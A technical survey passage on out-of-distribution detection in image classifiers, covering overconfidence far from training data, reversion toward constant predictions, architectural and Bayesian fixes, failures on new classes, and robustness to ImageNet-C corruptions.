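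Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, measured confidence far from the training data using artificial data with two features and two classes. Most of the training points lay within a distance of 30 from the centre. At distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, ReLU ensembles and dropout networks gave one class a probability near 1, usually with an estimated uncertainty near zero. In one setting, the members of an ensemble diverged and its uncertainty was high but erratic. A Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between an input and the training points, kept its probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty. Changing the size of the ReLU networks or the learning rate sometimes produced less extreme probabilities, but mainly in networks that also did badly on normal data.

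### Images stay inside a box

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Measurements in a table may grow this way, for example when someone enters a weight in grams instead of kilograms. But pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so every image lies in a bounded box, and a ray may leave the box long before it reaches its last region. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images.

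To test how much of the effect remains after clipping, the researchers multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values back to the range from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the share of clipped images with confidence above 95%. The second and third columns give average confidence on ordinary test images and on smoother, unscaled noise.

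| Training data | Test images | Unscaled noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Still above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99% | 46% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 83% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 61% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Confidence stayed very high on nearly all the clipped images, so the box of allowed pixel values contains meaningless inputs that a classifier labels with near certainty. These inputs are unusual, though, because multiplying a noise image by 8 pushes about seven in eight of its values above the upper limit, and clipping then makes the image mostly white. All four classifiers were less confident on unscaled noise than on real test images.

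The CIFAR-10 classifier also shows that, inside the box, confidence can be higher on inputs farther from the training data. Its confidence averaged 83% on noise and 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training data far more closely.

### Reversion to the best constant guess

For many realistic changes to images and text, confidence falls as the inputs become more unusual. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks' predictions with what they call the optimal constant solution, the prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this solution equals the class frequencies in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of 10%.

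The experiments covered eight datasets. The shifted inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from another country and product reviews by different customers. To measure the size of a shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple model to tell the training data from the shifted data. Its score was 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. The pattern held for image and text networks and for three loss functions.

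The result for reviews is weaker evidence than the others. To make that shift larger, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that had been misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes even without a shift.

The drift also usually stops well short of the constant guess. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers, which is lower than its 95% on normal images but far above the 10% of a constant guess.

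Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a loss of signal across the layers. After training, each weight matrix responds mainly to a small set of directions, which the features of normal inputs tend to share. The features of a shifted input overlap less with those directions, so multiplying them by the matrix produces a smaller vector. This loss accumulates over the layers until the output depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of input. When the researchers removed the signal near the end of the network and kept only the constants, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

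Suppose a three-class classifier has equal biases, and a normal cat image contributes 6 to the "cat" logit and nothing to the other two. The confidence in "cat" is then 0.995. If a shift halves the contribution to 3, the confidence falls to 0.91. It falls to 0.69 when the contribution is 1.5, and to one third when the contribution is zero.

Predictions don't revert to the constant guess when an unusual input produces a strong signal. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits adversarially, by changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, the features became larger instead of smaller and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces reverted when the researchers blurred its inputs, but not when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces,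 possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. New classes that share features with known ones may also produce a strong signal.

The constant guess can be highly confident. If 99% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with a probability of 99%, and a network that reverts to it on an unusual scan will give that scan the same probability.

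Kang and colleagues therefore trained the network to estimate the reward for each possible action: +1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, while abstaining gives 0, so a network whose estimates revert to these averages will abstain. In their tests, it abstained more often as the distribution shift grew, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

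### How both results can hold

The theorem concerns inputs that keep their direction and grow in size, whereas the experiments changed the content of inputs that stayed within a normal range. The same network can be less confident on inputs with changed content and still become very confident as those inputs grow. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis mostly uses ReLU networks without bias terms, in which doubling the input doubles every logit. Suppose a normal input has a logit gap of 6, and a shifted input of the same size has a gap of only 0.6 because little of its signal passes through the network. The confidence on the shifted input is 0.65. Multiplying that input by 20 raises the gap to 12 and the confidence to 0.999994. The analysis excludes this scaling by limiting the size of the inputs.

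The number of input dimensions may also matter. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied the limit of infinitely wide networks. They suggest that with very many dimensions, the output changes little as long as inputs are fairly small, and that this region can include most unfamiliar inputs. They also note that training examples in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular, which makes the conditions their proof requires for runaway outputs unlikely.

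Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently, by arguing that runaway growth occurs only in networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside a network. They point out that a softmax output cannot diverge. However, the logits behind it can, and as the gap between the largest logit and the others grows, the top class's probability approaches 1. Reversion does not require normalisation either, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends with and without it.

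Reversion is therefore usually the better guide for a detector that receives ordinary photographs, although it is only a tendency. The theorem matters more for tabular data, sensor readings and time-series forecasts, where a single value can move far outside its usual range.

### Architectural repairs

The simplest fix is to keep the logits from growing. Layer normalisation rescales each input's vector at some layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the rescaled vector is no larger for a huge input than for an ordinary one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, observe that layer normalisation keeps the confidence from tending to 1. Batch normalisation does not have this effect, because it rescales new inputs with statistics from the training data.

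Ziomek and colleagues proved that one layer-normalisation step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded. They also trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% without it. But a bounded output can still be far too confident. If the logit gap levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 0.99995.

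Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for outliers, with a logit that depends on the squares of the features and has only positive weights. As the features grow, this logit eventually overtakes those of the known classes, which grow only linearly. For example, if a known class has a logit of $2h$ and the extra class has $0.1h^2$, the known class leads by 20 to 10 at $h=10$, but the extra class leads by 90 to 60 at $h=30$. In a ReLU network, the extra class has the highest logit far from the training data in almost every direction. They train it on auxiliary outliers to make it useful closer to the training data.

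*ContraMap* (2026), a method for robots that map their surroundings, trains an ordinary extra class on noise spread widely over the input space. An ideal classifier would give that class a higher probability where normal data are rarer. If normal data and noise are equally common in training and the noise has a uniform density of 0.01, the probability is 0.01 where the density of normal data is 0.99, 0.5 where it is 0.01, and 1 where it is zero. Beyond the range of the noise, a version that uses a ReLU network could still become confident in a known class.

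Bayesian methods replace fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that treating only the last layer in this way is enough to control confidence far from the data. With an uncertain gap of mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a standard approximation to the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

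If both the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion to distance, $u$ approaches a constant. A mean of $2x$ and a standard deviation of $x$ give a limiting confidence of 0.96, which is still high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) therefore adds infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the confidence falls to its minimum.

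Another approach estimates how common an input's features are. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) does this for predictions about single cells. It applies a theorem that the estimated density of a ReLU network's features falls to zero along almost every ray if the rows of the last region's matrix are linearly independent. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) sets a stricter standard for networks built from splines, which are smooth curves joined at points called knots. It requires uncertainty to increase steadily with distance from the nearest training point or knot. Checking this everywhere is infeasible, so the paper estimates it from sampled points.

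These guarantees apply only far from the training data, so outliers close to it need another method. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and on the most confidently classified variations of them. For CIFAR-10, this cut the share of clipped noise images with a confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4% and raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98. But on CIFAR-100 photographs, the average confidence stayed at 76% and the AUROC at about 0.85.

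## Why learned features and label uncertainty miss new classes

A classifier trained to give low confidence on noise can still give high confidence on images of a new class, as Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did on many CIFAR-100 photographs. A detector can flag such images only if their features differ from those of the known classes or the classifier's highest class probability drops, and ordinary training ensures neither.

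### What a classifier has to keep

Telling $k$ classes apart takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits of information per image, which is 2 bits for four classes and 10 for a thousand. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, therefore expects a classifier to discard the rest of the information in the image. Some of what it discards may be what distinguishes a new class from the known ones. If two images have the same features, no score computed from the features or the logits can tell them apart, because the logits are computed from the features alone.

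Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy on those classes. When they then gave it pictures of dogs and plotted the two directions along which the features varied most, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and a face are presumably enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. Learning a feature that separates cats from dogs would have done little to lower the training loss.

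Confidence can fail in the same way. The team trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, and the network labelled dogs as trucks with confidence nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

The 10 bits are a minimum, and real networks keep more information than that. Developers routinely reuse features learned on one set of classes to recognise others, which would hardly work if networks kept only 10 bits. Researchers have to measure how much information a network keeps and how much of it a detector uses.

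### Missing information and misused information

Li and colleagues measured both with an oracle, a detector that has access to the outliers in advance. They trained a linear classifier on the features of normal images and outliers, then tested it on held-out features of both kinds. They estimated the error from indistinguishable features as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC.

A second comparison estimates the error from irrelevant features. The team ran principal component analysis on the normal and outlier features together to find the directions along which they vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC with Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the distance scores 0.70 on all features and 0.82 on the best selection, while the oracle scores 0.92. Then 0.08 of the error comes from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones, and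 the remaining 0.10 from other weaknesses of the distance.

Irrelevant features make outliers harder to detect because Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations in all directions. For example, normal images might vary in 500 independent directions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with outliers shifted by 4 in only one of them. That direction alone gives an AUROC above 0.99. But for normal images, the sum over all 500 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 32, and the shift adds only 16. The AUROC falls to about 0.64, even though the sum still includes the direction that separates the outliers.

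The experiments used two ResNets and two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), all trained on ImageNet. The outliers were textures, nature photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images whose classes do not overlap in meaning with ImageNet's 1,000. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers. Selecting the best directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it removed nearly all the error that a better score could have removed.

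Developers cannot make this selection in practice, because it depends on the outliers. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and nature photographs. Two refinements of the distance, designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data, brought little or no improvement on the vision transformers.

The error from indistinguishable features fell only slowly as models grew. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on an internet-scale collection of images. With this model, indistinguishable features still lowered the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by more than 5 points. DINOv2 learns its features without class labels, so classification training alone cannot explain the remaining error.

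Li and colleagues call this error "irreducible", which is slightly too strong because their oracle is linear, and a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. Garrepalli's earlier study adds a useful check by training the whole network on both the known and the new classes. If detection then succeeds, the images and the architecture were adequate and the problem was the ordinary training. He concluded that both the features and the scores needed improvement.

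### Overlap and extrapolation

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, compared the damage from overlapping features with the damage from the extrapolation described in the last section, where confidence rises as inputs move away from the data. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as outliers. Their baseline score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread out.

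They then replaced it with an estimate of how common an input's features are in the training data. This estimate can flag an outlier that lies far beyond the known classes but gets a confident label. They attributed the error this removed to extrapolation and to normal images with ambiguous labels, and the remaining error to overlap.

| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to overlap |
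|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.963 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 0.884 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap was the larger cause on average, and by far the larger for colour photographs, but extrapolation mattered more for the two simplest datasets. The overlap figures are probably too high because they include every failure of the density estimate. In Li and colleagues' terms, some of this error would come from irrelevant features, and an oracle could have avoided it.

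### Detecting the absence of the familiar

Confidence detects new classes more often than this overlap between features would suggest. To explain this, Pearce and colleagues describe a network as a filter for the patterns that distinguish its classes. An outlier usually contains fewer of these patterns, so the network gives it a shorter feature vector and lower confidence, much as in Kang and colleagues' account of lost signal. To test the idea, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white images to a network trained on small images of digits. The images that received the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable traces of digits.

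Dietterich and Guyer (2022) generalise this in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, arguing that detectors based on logits succeed mainly because new objects lack familiar features, and hardly at all because the network detects new ones. Their preferred score is the maximum logit, which *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) had proposed after finding that feature vectors grow much more during training for known classes than for unknown ones. In a network that Dietterich and Guyer trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

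To check that the missing features concerned the object and not its background, they blurred the objects in photographs and recorded which features changed. Across 857 images of new classes, nearly all the variation in the maximum logit came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, weaker responses from these features lowered the logit by 6.2, compared with 1.3 for all the other groups of features together.

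The hypothesis also makes predictions. One is that the maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance at finding new classes, because it gives weight only to features that matter for the predicted class. The AUROCs agree:

| Data (known and new classes) | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 and 4) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 and 10) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
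| ImageNette (6 and 4) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes (1,000 and 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes (1,000 and 1,000) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Another prediction is that hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The third is that training on more classes should help by producing more specific features. Dietterich and Guyer added 80 classes to the ten known ones from CIFAR-100 and scored images using only the ten original logits. The AUROC for ten unseen classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.588 on the same network.

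This kind of detector misses new classes in predictable cases. If a photograph contains a familiar object beside a new one, the familiar object keeps the maximum logit high. The detector also tends to mistake a new class for a known one with high confidence when the two share most of their features, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the familiarity trap. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new features that the network does not represent well, and miss fewer when they also score the part of the input that the network's features leave unexplained.

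Sometimes the features contain evidence that an input is novel, but the final layer loses it. A class logit is a weighted sum of features, so a feature with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.05, however strange that value is for the class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training produces many such small weights because each class has to ignore features that serve the others. For one ImageNet class, 40 known images had an average logit of 8.96, compared with 8.14 for the most confidently misclassified unknown images. A score that also compared the unweighted features with the class average gave 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. The example was deliberately hard, but it shows that the features can still contain evidence of novelty when the logits separate known and unknown images poorly.

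Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute that new classes reliably produce shorter feature vectors. They see no consistent pattern across networks, and some earlier experiments found longer vectors. The familiarity hypothesis is therefore best supported for the kinds of network that Dietterich and Guyer tested.

### Neural collapse and domain feature collapse

Long training changes how the features are arranged, as well as their content. In neural collapse, the features of each class contract towards a single point, the class means spread out evenly, and each class's weight vector lines up with its mean. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means approaches $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle approaches 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten.

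Spreading a network's final-layer weights evenly helps confidence-based detection. Pearce and colleagues fixed these weights in different arrangements in a small network and trained the remaining layers on three MNIST digits, with pictures of clothing as outliers. Every version had a test accuracy above 99%, but the AUROC was 0.99 with evenly spread weights and between 0.70 and 0.74 with three uneven arrangements. Evenly spread weights leave more room near the boundaries between classes, where an outlier gets a low confidence.

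Collapse cannot help when a new class lands inside a known cluster, as the dogs did. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images, and that longer training can make the features less useful for other tasks. They cite experiments by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved outlier detection but made networks generalise less well to shifted data. In their own benchmark, the best score depended on the degree of collapse, and scores that compare an input with class centres or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed features. Using only eight measurements of collapse, they could recommend detectors for a new network. Their recommendations came 55–80% closer to the best available choice than the strongest single detector did.

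Domain feature collapse is a claim about lost information. Suppose all the training images are X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to distinguish one disease from another, yet it would immediately expose a photograph of a house number. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an idealised classifier discards such information. They consider features $z$ that minimise

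$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

1. The first term penalises everything the features retain about the input, and the second rewards what they reveal about the label.
2. The proof assumes that the properties marking the domain are independent of those marking the class. Retaining them therefore adds to the penalty and earns no reward.
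3. The minimum that still keeps all the information about the label has no information about the domain.

Cross-entropy contains no explicit penalty like the first term, so a real network need not reach this minimum. The experiments suggest that the network loses only some of the information about the domain. A ResNet-50 classified images of colon tissue, and the outliers came from eight unrelated collections. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 53% on the outliers, and 38% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like tissue. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features reached 13% with the same network, so its features must have kept much of the domain information. The paper acknowledges that it does not measure this information directly.

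Features from a pretrained network had the opposite weakness. Across ten single-domain datasets, distances in the features of an unmodified DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 0.9% on foreign images but 80% on new classes from the same domain. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the narrow dataset made foreign images hard to detect again, with an FPR95 of 39% for a ResNet-50's softmax confidence. Yang, Kar and colleagues propose filtering images first with the unmodified network and then with a detector on the fine-tuned one. With nearest-neighbour distances in both stages, the FPR95 fell to 2.5% for foreign images but stayed at 64% for new classes within the domain.

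One could also look for the missing information in earlier layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of several pretrained networks one at a time and found that a single middle layer rarely beat the last. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP considerably but barely helped supervised vision transformers. With ImageNet as the normal data, one CLIP model's average FPR95 fell from 42% to 31%, although for one set of scene photographs it rose from 37% to 46%. However, the experiments read the middle layers through each network's own final projection or classification layer, so they could have missed information that the middle layers hold in another form.

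### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Even with good features, class probabilities answer a different question from the one a detector needs answered. If outliers make up a share $\alpha$ of all inputs and have density $q(x)$, while normal inputs have density $p(x)$, the probability that an input is an outlier is

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, q(x)}{\alpha\, q(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)}$$

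Softmax probabilities estimate how the known classes compare with one another at $x$, but they don't estimate $q(x)$ or $\alpha$. Li and colleagues distinguished label uncertainty, which is about which known class $x$ belongs to, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether $x$ is out of distribution, and tested cases in which the two diverge.

Many ImageNet images contain objects from more than one class. A classifier might reasonably give a photograph of a laptop on a desk a probability of 0.5 for each class. A threshold on confidence may then flag the photograph as an outlier, even though it comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select the images to which several labels applied. Logit-based scores distinguished these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

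Ambiguous normal images also make outliers harder to detect because they lower the confidence threshold needed to accept most normal images. Suppose every normal image has a confidence above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 then accepts all of them and flags an outlier at 0.7. If one normal image in ten is ambiguous, with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accepting 95% of normal images requires a threshold of about 0.55, and the same outlier is accepted.

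The reverse error is missing an outlier because the classifier labels it confidently. Confidence had a similar distribution on photographs of striped textures and on normal ImageNet images, and logit-based scores did little better than guessing at telling the two apart. A striped cloth belongs to none of ImageNet's classes, but it may have a strong feature that the classifier uses to recognise one of them.

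Li and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of over 60% for logit-based scores across 14 ImageNet models, but individual results varied widely. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence accepted 83% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2. Using the maximum logit instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%.

Logit-based scores did even worse in a similar test on text, where a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, every logit-based score had an FPR95 of at least 95%, which is no better than guessing. This result is less alarming than it looks because the caption dataset uses the same three labels. The change is a covariate shift, and a model that labels the new pairs correctly has no need to reject them.

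Combining features with logits does not reliably fix both weaknesses. Li and colleagues added the normalised scores of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence, which helped some models with textures but gave no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores miss an outlier whose features match those of a known class.

### Ensembles and the effect of more data

Bayesian methods and ensembles split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inputs whose label is inherently ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and researchers measure it by the disagreement among models that fit the data:

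$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the individual models, and $I(y;\theta)$ is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights.

Splitting entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts does deal with ambiguous normal images. If two models both give an image a probability of 0.5 for "desk" and 0.5 for "laptop", the total entropy is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If, for a second image, one model gives "desk" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is epistemic. A detector that uses only the epistemic part would accept the first image and flag the second.

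Disagreement measures how much is still unknown about the best classifier for the known classes, so it shrinks as the model sees more examples of those classes. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited normal data, the model's weights would be known exactly and epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, even though outliers would still exist.

Suppose an outlier produces an average logit gap of 4 between two classes, with a standard deviation of 4 due to uncertain weights. The approximation from the last section gives a confidence of 0.81. If the features are fixed and the developers collect a hundred times as much normal data, the standard deviation typically shrinks by a factor of ten, to 0.4. The confidence then rises to 0.98, the same to two decimals as with no uncertainty. Li and colleagues observed this pattern with a Bayesian final layer that separated airplanes, dogs and trucks.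 As they added training data, outlier detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

This argument applies only when the data determine the model, as they can for a final layer on fixed features. But equally accurate whole networks can disagree outside the support of the training distribution, however much data they are trained on. An ideal Bayesian method that included every such network could therefore stay uncertain about outliers even with unlimited training data.

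Practical methods use only a few networks, usually with the same architecture and training procedure, and these may all lack the same feature. Five classifiers that each learned to recognise cats by their fur will make the same prediction for a dog. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty on top of familiar features, and suggest that an ensemble needs members with different features to do much better. Pearce and colleagues report that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve AUROC by only 1 to 5 points over softmax confidence.

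### Unreliable or useless

Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on normal data to detect outliers is fundamentally misguided. Much of the opposing evidence comes from benchmarks. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence has AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 across common datasets and networks, far better than guessing.

Pretraining can raise the scores further. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, the AUROC averaged 0.995 for softmax entropy and was close to 1 for feature density. But their five datasets, of satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves, hardly resemble one another. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found that the AUROC of softmax confidence generally rose with accuracy on normal images, almost linearly up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data made more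 difference. Some of the best models had trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, and their AUROC jumped with almost no change in accuracy. Part of the benefit of pretraining therefore comes from the network having already seen classes that are new to the final classifier.

Poor results can also come from a faulty benchmark. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a benchmark of scanned documents on which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below guessing. The near-outlier test used memos as the outliers, but the network had trained on memos and the normal data used to fit the detector included them, so the detector was right to rank them as normal. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC on memos rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

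Such contamination doesn't explain most failures. Where it occurs, a supervised reader separates the supposed outliers almost perfectly, while every detector fitted to normal data does badly. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard pairs of normal and outlier data and found it in one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers, a pair that is difficult even without contamination. In 19 clean settings, the supervised reader reached AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data matched it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that much of the useful information is present but hard to use without examples of the outliers.

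The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing is also weaker than it seems. The formula for the right measure includes $q(x)$, the density of the outliers, which nobody knows in advance. A detector built from normal data alone must substitute something for it, and Li and colleagues raise a related objection to generative models. Adding an outlier class supplies examples from $q$, but they found that this worked only when the examples closely resembled the later outliers. So a score that measures something else can still be useful if it tends to agree with the right measure. Familiarity often does, because most things that are not cats, dogs or trucks lack the features of all three.

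It is therefore fairer to call these scores unreliable than useless, but this is still a serious problem because normal data do not reveal when a score will fail. In Yang, Kar and colleagues' experiments, softmax confidence from the colon tissue classifier had an FPR95 of 3% when the outliers were chest X-rays and 96% when they were textures. The classifier and its accuracy on normal images were the same in both tests, and only a test with textures could have exposed the problem.

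## What happens when familiar inputs are corrupted

A photo of a cat in fog still has a correct label, unlike a photo of an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. A classifier can therefore respond well to a corrupted image either by predicting the right class or by lowering its confidence enough for a detector to flag the image.

### From a clean image to a noisy one

Kang and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the car images in CIFAR-10. As the noise increased, the average predicted probabilities of the classes moved towards being equal, an example of the drift towards a constant prediction described earlier.

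The features of different classes also become harder to tell apart. *Mint* (2025) tested CLIP on 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity and found that, for every type, the variance within each class and the variance between classes both shrank as severity rose. The variance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, so the classifier did worst where corrupted images of different classes, such as cats and trucks, had nearly the same features. The correlation alone does not prove that the lower variance between classes causes the errors.

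A classifier can give the same answer for almost every corrupted image. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and three ImageNet networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 everyday classes. Under strong noise, a ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the classes. A small constant bias towards one class would be enough to cause this. If noise left 15 logits equal and the "bottle" logit 0.2 higher, the network would answer "bottle" every time, with a confidence of only 7.5%. However, the favoured class also depended on the distortion. Under phase noise, which randomly shifts the waves that make up an image, the network favoured "dog" and "bird", so some information about the distortion must have reached the output.

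### ImageNet-C

The standard test of this kind of damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
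- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. The rules discourage training networks on the test corruptions but allow any other training data. The benchmark measures average performance under ordinary corruptions, unlike adversarial tests, which measure performance under the worst small change to an image.

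Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, with error rate $E_{s,c}$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE), which is 100% for AlexNet by definition. A second version, relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to an average of 80%, and a newer network's from 23.9% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, well below AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5, or 99%, because the corruption raised both networks' error by almost the same amount.

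In the original results, error on clean images fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50, and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100% to 76.7%. But relative mCE, which measures how much corruption raises the error, showed no real gain in robustness. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

### Where recent models stand

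The best recent models do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several pretrained networks by freezing them and training a linear classifier on the features of each. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DINOv3 scored 19.6, its predecessor DINOv2 24.1, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images with captions, 30.0. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of 58% for ResNet-50.

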